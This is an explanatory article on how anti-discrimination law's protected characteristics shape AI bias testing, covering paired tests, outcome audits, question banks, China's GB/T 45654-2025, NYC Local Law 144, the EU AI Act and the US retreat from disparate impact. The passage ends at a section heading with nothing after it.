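# Protected characteristics in anti-discrimination law as categories for testing AI systems for bias

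## Basic terms of discrimination law and bias testing

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders, public bodies and some other decision-makers to treat people worse because of certain attributes, such as sex, race, age and disability. These attributes are called protected characteristics (some statutes use "protected grounds" or "protected classes"). Researchers and regulators who test AI systems for bias usually take their categories from the legal lists. They might check whether a system that screens job applications rejects more women than men, or whether it marks an application down when the applicant's name is changed. These checks alone do not establish whether a system is lawful. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) warn that there is usually no single answer to what score on a fairness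 metric would satisfy the law.

### Characteristics, groups and lists

A characteristic is a respect in which people differ, and a group is a set of people who are alike in that respect. Sex is a protected characteristic, and women and men are groups. Other characteristics divide people less neatly. According to the *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010), the official commentary on Britain's main equality statute, an age group can be a single age or any range of ages. A twenty-one-year-old is therefore in the same group as people in their forties if the group is "under fifty", but not if it is "people in their forties". Race in the same Act includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, and a racial group may combine several of these, as "black Britons" does. Whoever brings a claim or runs a test therefore decides much of how people are grouped within the characteristics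 listed in the Act.

Britain's Equality Act has a closed list of nine protected characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, religion or belief, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose algorithm rejects an applicant for owning an Android phone. Phone choice may correlate with income, and many people would call the rejection unfair, but neither income nor poverty is on the list. The lender would be in legal difficulty only if the rule also disadvantaged one of the listed groups more than others.

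Other lists are open. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty, has a list of grounds that ends with "or other status". The UN committee that monitors the treaty (CESCR) interprets those words to cover further grounds of a comparable nature, usually ones that reflect the experience of vulnerable groups with a history of marginalisation. Its *General comment No. 20* (2009) includes disability, age, health status and place of residence among these grounds.

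European Union law has both open and closed lists of protected grounds. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names. The EU's equality directives, which member states must write into national law, cover fixed grounds whose number varies by setting. Weerts and colleagues count six in employment and only two, sex and racial or ethnic origin, in access to goods and services. A tester can check every ground on a closed list, but someone has to argue for each ground added to an open one. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, sees advantages and drawbacks in open-ended clauses and suggests that a better definition of what can count as a ground would meet some of the objections.

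Laws also differ in whom they protect within a characteristic. Sex and race discrimination laws protect everyone, so a man rejected for a job because he is a man has the same claim as a woman rejected because she is a woman. Most disability law protects only disabled people. Under the Equality Act, for example, it is not discrimination to treat a disabled person more favourably than someone who is not disabled. A British employer would therefore have a legal problem to look into if its screening system favoured women, but not if it favoured disabled applicants.

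### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, a woman with five years' experience applies for a job stacking shelves in a warehouse. The hiring manager assumes that women lack the strength for the work, so he rejects her and hires a man. In Britain and the EU, this is direct discrimination whether or not he bears women any ill will. The nearest US term, disparate treatment, requires discriminatory intent, and Weerts and colleagues conclude that the European concept will apply in more cases.

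To show worse treatment, a person usually needs a comparator, someone real or hypothetical who does not share the protected characteristic but whose circumstances are otherwise not materially different. For the warehouse applicant, this is a man with the same experience and the same ability to lift. If the man who got the job held a forklift licence that the job required and she did not, he is the wrong comparator and she needs another, who may be hypothetical. The Council of Europe's *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* reduces causation to whether the treatment would have been less favourable had the person been of a different sex, race or age. Pregnancy is an exception to the need for a comparator, because EU courts treat a detriment due to pregnancy as direct sex discrimination without one.

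The victim need not have the characteristic. If the manager sees the name Leslie on a man's application, assumes he is a woman and rejects him for that reason, that is discrimination by perception. The Explanatory Notes give a similar example, in which an employer rejects a white man because his African-sounding name makes the employer think he is black. If the manager rejects an applicant because his child is disabled, that is discrimination by association. Both are forms of direct discrimination. Acas, Britain's workplace advisory service, notes that the perception rule does not cover marriage and civil partnership or pregnancy and maternity.

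Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Suppose a company refuses to hire anyone under 1.70 metres. The rule applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men, so a woman of 1.63 metres who is rejected under it can claim indirect discrimination. In *Kalliri* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice treated the same height limit for police recruits as a matter of indirect, not direct, discrimination. Such a claim requires comparing how the rule affects women and men as groups. The applicant must also have suffered the group's disadvantage herself, so a tall woman who failed at the interview could not complain of the height rule.

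The company may still win if it shows that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as getting goods safely onto high shelves. If a step stool would work as well, the defence probably fails, because a decision-maker must use a less discriminatory means when it achieves the same aim. Direct discrimination has no general defence of this kind, although statutes make particular exceptions (in Britain an employer may justify direct age discrimination). The manager in the first version could not defend himself by proving that women on average lift less than men because, as Sargeant and Magnusson explain, the ban on direct discrimination applies even where the difference between the groups is real.

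The closest US term to indirect discrimination is disparate impact. An employer can defend a rule or a piece of software by pointing to a business need, but must give it up if a less discriminatory alternative meets the same need. The current federal administration has been trying to narrow this doctrine. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states reply that executive orders cannot change the statutes it is based on.

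### Three kinds of test

An outcome audit compares a system's decisions across groups of people. It requires real or simulated decisions and a record of which group each person belongs to. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports an outcome audit of 801 applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, rate each applicant from 1 to 5, and counted everyone at or above a cut-off as selected. The files did not record race or gender, so the researchers coded both by hand from the interview videos. With the cut-off at 5, the model selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, though the sample was too small for precise estimates. The racial pattern reversed with the cut-off at 4, and the groups were nearly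 level with it at 3.

The result of such an audit can therefore depend on where the employer sets the cutoff. Nor is a gap enough to establish its cause. Gaebler and colleagues point out that women and minority applicants in this pool may simply have been better qualified. An outcome audit comes closest to showing indirect discrimination, since both involve a common procedure with unequal results, but it does not test whether the procedure is justified.

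A paired test gives the system two inputs that differ only in a signal of a protected characteristic. Economists used the method on human employers before it was used on AI systems. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The tester needs documents to alter and a signal that the system will detect, but no data on real people's group membership.

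Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and standardised details that might contradict the indicated race or gender, so that differences in qualifications could not explain a gap in ratings between versions. Across the eight language models they tested, women received moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally received higher ratings than white applicants.

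Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, testing fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of candidates each. The model answered yes or no to every candidate, so a gap could come only from pairs in which one candidate got a yes and the other a no. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen models released since then showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues count a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment, as it would be under a law that protects everyone.

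The paired test is the bias test closest to direct discrimination. Its two inputs serve as an applicant and a comparator constructed for the test, so it can examine causation as the Handbook frames it. *What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024) disagrees, arguing that a test that swaps names measures the effect of names, and that because names only correlate with race and gender, a gap in results is closer to disparate impact. This objection is strong in US law, where disparate treatment depends on intent, but looks weaker in Britain, where rejecting someone because his name makes him seem black is direct discrimination.

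Even when a paired test changes only the name, the cause of a difference in scores remains uncertain, because a name may also suggest social class and the system could be responding to that. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state each invented applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. The models could therefore usually infer these characteristics from the applications, but it is harder to establish whether the characteristics affected the scores. A paired test also cannot detect bias linked to details the tester leaves unchanged. A system that deletes names before it reads an application would pass a test that changes only names, but could still mark down a group through other details.

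In a question-bank test, a tester gives a language model a fixed set of prompts and marks whether each answer is discriminatory. The test needs no applicants or decisions. One widely used bank is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). As *Fairness Mediator* (2025) describes it, each item has a short context, a question and three possible answers, two of which refer to people from different social groups while the third is "Unknown". For example, the question might be who is bad at maths, and the possible answers a girl, a boy and "Unknown". The context contains the answer in some versions of an item but not in others. The tester counts the answers that follow the stereotype.

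BBQ's bias score runs from −1 to +1, and a positive score means the model's errors lean towards stereotypes. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports that, on items whose context supplies the answer, the model Mistral Large 3 scored +0.125 on nationality, +0.095 on disability and −0.047 on gender.

The legal meaning of these numbers is unclear, because nobody applied for anything and so nobody received worse treatment. The closest legal category is direct discrimination, since a model's choice of the girl reflects the same sort of assumption that the warehouse manager made. A statement alone can occasionally count as direct discrimination. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice held that an employer discriminates directly if he publicly declares that he will not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin, even with no identifiable victim. But that employer was describing his own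 hiring, and a model answering a quiz question is not an employer doing so.

In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) see a general mismatch between discrimination law and generative AI, because generated text often does not correspond to a decision about who gets a job or a loan. In one of their case studies, checking whether a model performed equally well across demographic groups did not reveal that using it could lead to fewer Black and Hispanic candidates being selected than white candidates.

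### From a disparity to a legal finding

A statistical disparity is evidence, but does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. The claimant must first make out a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination unless the defendant answers it. In an indirect discrimination claim, this involves identifying the rule, the group and the disadvantage. The burden then passes to the defendant, who can rebut the case or justify the rule.

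Statistics can show a disparity without explaining it, as in *Essop*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2017. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before promotion to certain grades. According to the judgment, reproduced by Employment Cases Update, the pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, and that of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. The likelihood of either gap arising by chance was 0.1%. Nobody knew why the gaps existed, and the Home Office argued that the 49 claimants had to prove the reason.

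The court held that the claimants only had to show that the assessment put their group at a disadvantage, not why it did. Statistics are a common way to show this. The court sent the claims back to the employment tribunal without ruling that the assessment was discriminatory. There, the Home Office could still try to justify the assessment, or show that a particular claimant had failed because he did not prepare or did not finish.

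In a companion appeal, Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain, challenged a pay scale that rewarded length of service. Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811, because the Prison Service had paid Muslim chaplains salaries only since 2002. The court accepted that the scale put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage, but he lost because the tribunal had found the scale proportionate while the employer moved to a shorter one.

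No fixed size of gap between groups determines whether there is discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy, and thought that on its face this did not show that a considerably smaller percentage of women could satisfy it. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that disparities carry little legal weight until someone has examined the context and legitimate differences between the groups. They add that the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate, is not a rigid legal definition, though papers on algorithmic fairness sometimes present it as one. A claimant in the EU may also succeed without statistics if other evidence raises a reasonable suspicion of discrimination.

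The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software is still at an early stage of this process. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge did not decide whether the claims are true.

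## How laws and standards turn lists into tests

A tester who works from a legal list will test for discrimination by health or regional origin only if the list includes them, and many lists omit them. The table compares five lists. The Chinese list comes from Digital Policy Alert's translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023.

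| Law | Sex | Health status | Regional origin | Open to further grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures, Article 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States: federal employment statutes | Yes | No, but disability and genetic information | No, but national origin | No |
| European Union: equality directives | Yes | No, but disability (in employment) | No, but racial or ethnic origin | No |
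| Britain: Equality Act 2010 | Yes | No, but disability | No, but nationality and ethnic or national origins | No |
| South Korea: National Human Rights Commission Act | Yes | Yes, as medical history | Yes | Yes |

A company might reject one applicant because she had tuberculosis as a student, and another because of the province he grew up in. In South Korea, both could point to a ground on the list. In Britain, she would have to show that her illness counts as a disability, and he would have to show that the rejection was related to his ethnic or national origins.

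The five laws also differ in what applicants can do about discrimination. The American, European and British laws allow them to bring a claim against the company. South Korea's commission investigates complaints and recommends remedies. China's Article 4 requires AI service providers to take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination when designing algorithms, choosing training data, building the model and running the service. Users can complain to the authorities, whose penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service. The Chinese measures exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so an employer's in-house CV screener would usually be exempt.

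### China's question bank

Article 4 leaves "effective measures" undefined, but a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, fills in much of the detail (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology...*, 2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which have to pass the test, were among the drafters.

The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting separatism to infringing copyright. Nine of them are types of discrimination in content: by ethnicity, beliefs, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation and health, plus a ninth category for all other types. This last category corresponds to the words "among others" at the end of Article 4. Providers must write questions for it too, and must decide for themselves which further characteristics to cover.

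To test a model, the provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out risky answers. Each of the nine kinds of discrimination and each of eight political and public-order risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so in a bank of 2,000 the provider can choose the topics of the remaining 870. The provider must update the bank at least once a month.

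The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people mark the answers. It also uses keyword lists or a classification model (software that sorts text into categories) to check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The 90% applies to the sample as a whole, and there is no separate minimum for any one risk. A model could therefore give a discriminatory answer to every question about regional origin and still pass:

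- In a bank of 2,000 with 50 regional questions, those questions make up 2.5% of the total.
- A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them.
- If the model fails all 25 and nothing else, it scores 97.5%.
- Even if the sample happened to include all 50, it would score 95%.

The same model could also fail every question on gender and health. The three subjects together account for 150 questions, or 7.5% of the bank, so the expected score is 92.5%. The model would score below 90% only if more than 100 of those 150 questions turned up in the sample. The expected number is 75, with a standard deviation of about 6, so this will almost never happen. A careful provider could write more questions on these subjects or report a score for each, but it can pass without doing either.

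A second part of the test checks whether models refuse too much. Without it, a provider could train a model to decline any question that mentioned women or illness. The provider must build another bank of at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, with at least 20 each on gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a random sample of at least 300. This limit has the same weakness as the 90% rule. If 20 of the 500 questions concern health, a model that refused all of them and answered everything else would refuse about 12 in 300, or 4%, and would usually pass. The bank must cover geography but not regional origin.

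The standard applies its list to training data too. A provider may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, which includes discriminatory content. Before training, people must also check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and find at least 96% of them acceptable. This percentage also covers all the risks together, so a sample of 4,000 texts could pass even if 160 of them disparaged people from one province, as long as the rest were acceptable.

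The strictness of the test also depends on who marks the answers. The standard lists discrimination based on regional origin but does not define it, and leaves each provider to set its own procedure for recognising it. Suppose a user asks why some landlords avoid tenants from a certain province, and the model replies with a list of common prejudices. Two providers whose models gave this same answer might score differently, because one might mark it as a fair explanation and the other as discriminatory.

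A more serious problem is that the markers judge answers one at a time. Suppose two people with the same CV ask a chatbot what starting salary to request. It tells the one from Shanghai to ask for 12,000 yuan a month and the one from Henan, a poorer inland province, to ask for 10,000. Both answers are polite and neither mentions a stereotype, so a marker who sees only one has no reason to fail it. The discrimination lies in the difference between the two answers, so adding questions to the bank or raising the pass mark to 100% would not help.

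A paired test would find the gap because it compares the two answers. It could miss insults aimed equally at people from both places, which the question bank would catch. The Chinese test is therefore better suited to detecting offensive content than unequal treatment, although Article 4 requires providers to prevent discrimination in general.

How much force the standard has is uncertain. The letters GB/T denote a recommended standard. The main text requires the 90% rate, but the size of the bank and the sampling method are in an appendix marked "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text into English, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. However, the standard supports the official filing process for services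 that could shape public opinion, so their providers have a practical reason to pass.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outcome audit of software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main duties. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how it scores them. The auditor reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

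This method can detect bias that the Chinese one misses, because it compares selection rates between groups. If a tool used equally polite language about men and women but recommended a much larger share of the men, the ratio would fall. But the audit covers very few characteristics. A tool could reject everyone over 50, or everyone who had taken a year off work for cancer treatment, and still have a perfect ratio for sex and race. Age and disability discrimination are illegal in New York, but Local Law 144 does not require the auditor to test for either.

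Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men must publish the figure but need not change the tool or stop using it. Rejected applicants, other companies and regulators can use the figure to act under ordinary discrimination law. The audit's usefulness therefore depends on how complete and accurate the published results are.

Many employers can avoid the audit. It is required only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer who treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors is not covered, and an outsider will find it hard to tell how much weight a recruiter really gave it.

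Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These were unproven, and one company may have accounted for several, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had complied.

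The department also relied on complaints, but many had little chance of reaching it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, which misdirected 75% of them. Violations that are detected can bring penalties of up to $1,500 each per day. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools.

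### The EU and Colorado

Article 10(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law". They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce the biases they find. The Act has no list of characteristics of its own and sets no pass mark. High-risk systems include software for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness. For example, a company that trained a CV screener on ten years of its own hiring decisions would have to consider whether those decisions had favoured men.

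The provider has to use other EU laws to work out which characteristics to examine. For a CV screener, these are the six employment grounds in the equality directives, but for a credit-scoring system there are only two. Article 10(2) also mentions fundamental rights, however, which brings in the Charter's open list of protected characteristics. The Act doesn't make clear whether a provider must therefore check its credit data for bias by regional origin.

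Article 10(2) requires providers to examine their data, but clean data do not guarantee fair decisions. A provider could balance the numbers of men and women in its training set and still produce a model that ranks women lower, for instance because the model learned from biased past decisions.

Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting one on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283. Providers will not have to follow it. Those who do will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, but only if the European Commission publishes a reference to the final version in the EU's Official Journal. EU legislators have postponed the Article 10 duties for recruitment, credit and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so providers have more time to prepare but still lack an official method.

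Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, went further than the EU's AI Act by addressing what a system did to people as well as the data behind it, but the state later reversed course. The act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful differences in treatment and in impact. Its list of protected characteristics was longer than the federal one and included reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. Like the AI Act, the Colorado act set no numerical limit.

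Colorado's legislators first delayed the 2024 act from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the act took effect, they passed SB 26-189, which repealed the act's duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A Colorado employer who uses AI to reject applicants because of their sex or disability still breaks the state's ordinary civil rights law.

### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

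American outcome audits grew out of disparate impact law. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, both of which excluded more Black workers than white ones and neither of which was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

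In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute. A claim that reaches trial has three steps, which might go as follows if a woman challenges a program that scores job applications:

1. She shows that the program causes a disparate impact on women.
2. The employer shows that the program is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

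In June 2026 the Justice Department advised a much narrower reading of Title VII. Its Office of Legal Counsel wrote *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute. The opinion concludes that unequal results should lead to liability only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The department said the opinion helps implement Executive Order 14281, in which President Trump rejected much of disparate-impact liability.

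The opinion would make each step harder for the woman in the example. She would have to separate the program's effect from every outside cause, such as a difference in qualifications between the men and women who applied. The employer would only have to show that the program was a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that workplace requirements and selection procedures are job-related. She would then need specific evidence that an alternative worked equally well, and she would lose if its cost or effectiveness were open to reasonable debate.

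The opinion's main argument is that fear of liability leads employers to discriminate. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. By discarding the results for that reason, the city treated the successful candidates worse because of their race. An employer who adjusts a hiring model until its impact ratios look right could face the same accusation.

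The difficulty is real, but *Ricci* only partly supports the opinion. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. Employers were therefore already forbidden to take race-based action merely because they had seen a gap. The text of the 1991 amendment also doesn't require any likelihood of intent at the first step, where the claimant has to show that a practice "causes a disparate impact". The Office of Legal Counsel reaches its reading by arguing that the broader one would be unconstitutional. A court might agree, but it would have to give *Griggs* a much smaller role than it has had for over fifty years.

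The opinion also attacks the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counted as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it, for example by showing that people with higher scores did better at the job. The opinion objects to the paperwork, counting 34 essential items of documentation for one type of validation study, 19 for another and 25 for a third. It also calls racial categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary, and New York City's audits use much the same categories.

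The four-fifths rule comes from these guidelines. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind their selection standards, including the rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), from SHRM, the main American association of human resources managers, describes the measure as a final rule. The commission voted the same day to stop collecting large employers' annual figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of their staff, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

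Rescinding the guidelines does not repeal the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's note whose title overstates its conclusion, points out that the June opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. An employer whose software selects fewer women or fewer Black applicants can still face several kinds of claim:

- Private plaintiffs can sue for disparate impact under Title VII, and courts will decide whether to accept the Justice Department's reading.
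- States can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter than the federal ones.
- Older workers can bring disparate-impact claims under a separate age discrimination statute, which the June opinion expressly leaves alone.
- Disabled applicants can challenge selection criteria that screen them out under the Americans with Disabilities Act.
- Anyone can sue for disparate treatment, and the opinion accepts that statistics may be part of the evidence of intent.

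Employers may even be worse off without the guidelines. They could previously defend a hiring test by following a validation method that federal agencies had approved and courts had long accepted. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), written in July before the vote, warned that rescission would remove this safe harbour but not the liability. Courts might keep using the same validation principles, and an employer that had discarded its records would then struggle to defend itself. The EEOC was handling the duty to keep those records in a separate proposal, and expected the change to the selection standards to take effect in January 2027.

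The four-fifths rule was never part of Title VII, so removing it from the EEOC's guidelines does not change what a claimant has to prove. The EEOC said in its summary that the plan would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. Auditors can still use 0.8 as a convention for deciding which gaps to investigate.

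## Defining the groups and comparing them

Before checking a ratio against 0.8, an auditor has to decide what the legal ground means in the data, which categories it has and how to place each person in one, because a statute does not supply ready-made groups to compare. Researchers call this operationalisation. Two auditors who do it differently can reach opposite results from the same applications.

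### From a legal ground to groups

A British employer that wants to know whether its CV screener disadvantages applicants because of race must first choose which aspect of race to test. Suppose one applicant was born in Leicester to Indian parents and has a British passport. If the test uses nationality, she is in the same group as most white applicants, and a screener that marks down Indian surnames could pass. If the test uses ethnic origin with a single "white" category, it could miss a screener that marks down Polish applicants.

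The employer must also decide who assigns an applicant to a group. She could state her ethnicity on a form, an observer could judge it from a video, or the employer could take it from an existing record. Gaebler and colleagues used observers in their Texas audit. The resulting labels sometimes differ. An observer's label suits a test for direct discrimination, because a screener might reject her for seeming Indian regardless of how she identifies. Her own answer usually suits a test for indirect discrimination, which concerns how a rule affects actual members of the group.

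A form limits the answers people can give. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a hiring platform where applicants chose among the US government's racial categories, although the most common city in the data was London. A Londoner of Indian descent and one of Chinese descent would probably both tick "Asian", and the data could not then show whether the platform treated them differently. Some tests use even fewer categories. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests an audit method on American census data and sorts everyone into white and non-white.

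The choice of population matters just as much. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a well-known case from the 1970s, in which the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because more women applied to the departments that rejected most applicants. The university-wide figures show women's overall chances of admission, but finding out how each department treated its applicants requires the departmental figures.

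An audit can also start too late to include everyone affected by bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment instead of testing a single algorithm. It cites a 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who found that advertisements for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men even though the advertiser had targeted both equally. An audit of the resulting applications would leave out the women who never saw the advertisements.

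### The impact ratio and the role of chance

Once the groups and the population are defined, the auditor can calculate impact ratios. If a screener selects 150 of 500 men and 110 of 500 women, the selection rates are 30% and 22%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's higher rate gives the women an impact ratio of about 0.73. This is below 0.8, so it counts as a sign of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule.

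The ratio alone does not show whether the gap could be due to chance. Auditors usually check this with a z-test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect in samples of that size:

1. Across both groups, the screener selected 260 of 1,000 people, or 26%.
2. If men and women really had the same chance of selection, the gap between two groups of 500 would typically vary by √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 2.8 percentage points.
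3. The actual gap is 8 points, so z is 8/2.8, or about 2.9.

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because equal chances would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time. The z for this gap is well above 1.96. If the screener instead selected 15 of 50 men and 11 of 50 women, the rates and the ratio would be the same, but z would fall to about 0.9. The gap would be four people, which chance could easily explain. A biased screener could also produce these figures, so they would not show that the screener is fair.

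In very large samples, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. With 500,000 men and 500,000 women, selection rates of 30% and 29.7% give a z of about 3.3, although the impact ratio is 0.99. Bommasani and colleagues therefore follow the EEOC's practice and count adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Selection rates of 30% and 22% fail the four-fifths rule, but rates of 90% and 82% give a ratio of 0.91 and pass, even though the gap is 8 points in both cases. An auditor who reports only the impact ratio would miss that, in the second case, the screener rejects 18% of women and 10% of men, so a woman is nearly twice as likely to be turned down.

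### Merging and splitting groups

The way an auditor groups people can determine the result. Suppose an employer selects 40% of applicants from region A, 20% from region B and 30% from region C. Region B's impact ratio is 0.5, a clear failure. If A and B have equal numbers of applicants and the auditor merges them, the merged region's rate is 30%, the same as C's. The comparison then shows no gap, even though the employer still selects applicants from B at half the rate of those from A.

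The result also depends on the reference group. Compared with A, the most selected region, C has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. But Sargeant and Magnusson explain that the Equality Act defines indirect discrimination by comparing people who have a characteristic with people who do not. An auditor using that definition would compare C with A and B combined and find no difference.

Splitting groups can reveal a disadvantage that affects people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as Black women. Researchers call these intersectional groups. In the following example each group has 200 applicants:

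| Group | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 80 | 40% |
| White women | 76 | 38% |
| Black men | 76 | 38% |
| Black women | 56 | 28% |

The screener selects 39% of men and 33% of women, a ratio of 0.85. It also selects 39% of white applicants and 33% of Black applicants, so an audit that checked sex and race separately would pass it on both. But the selection rate for Black women is 0.70 times the rate for white men, and the difference has a z-score of about 2.5.

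Paired tests can miss the combined effect of characteristics such as race and sex if they vary only one at a time. Gao and colleagues found that language models that favoured white names also tended to favour men's names. This suggests that a Black woman could face both disadvantages with the same model, but separate averages for race and sex don't measure their combined effect.

Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 groups. Adding four age bands and whether a person is disabled makes 112, so an employer with 1,000 applicants would have an average of about nine in each. Few gaps between groups that small could be statistically significant. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor who made one for each of the 112 groups would also expect five or six false alarms from a fair screener.

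New York City's Local Law 144 requires ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, but lets the auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate. This option is useful because a very small group can distort the ratios of other groups. If the tool selects three of the four people in a group, and that 75% is the highest rate, a group with a rate of 30% has a ratio of only 0.4.

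But a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small, and a minimum number of people would work better. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 900, even though that is easily large enough to test. A group of four would have to stay in an audit of 200, because it would make up exactly 2%.

### A hiring tool that passed in aggregate

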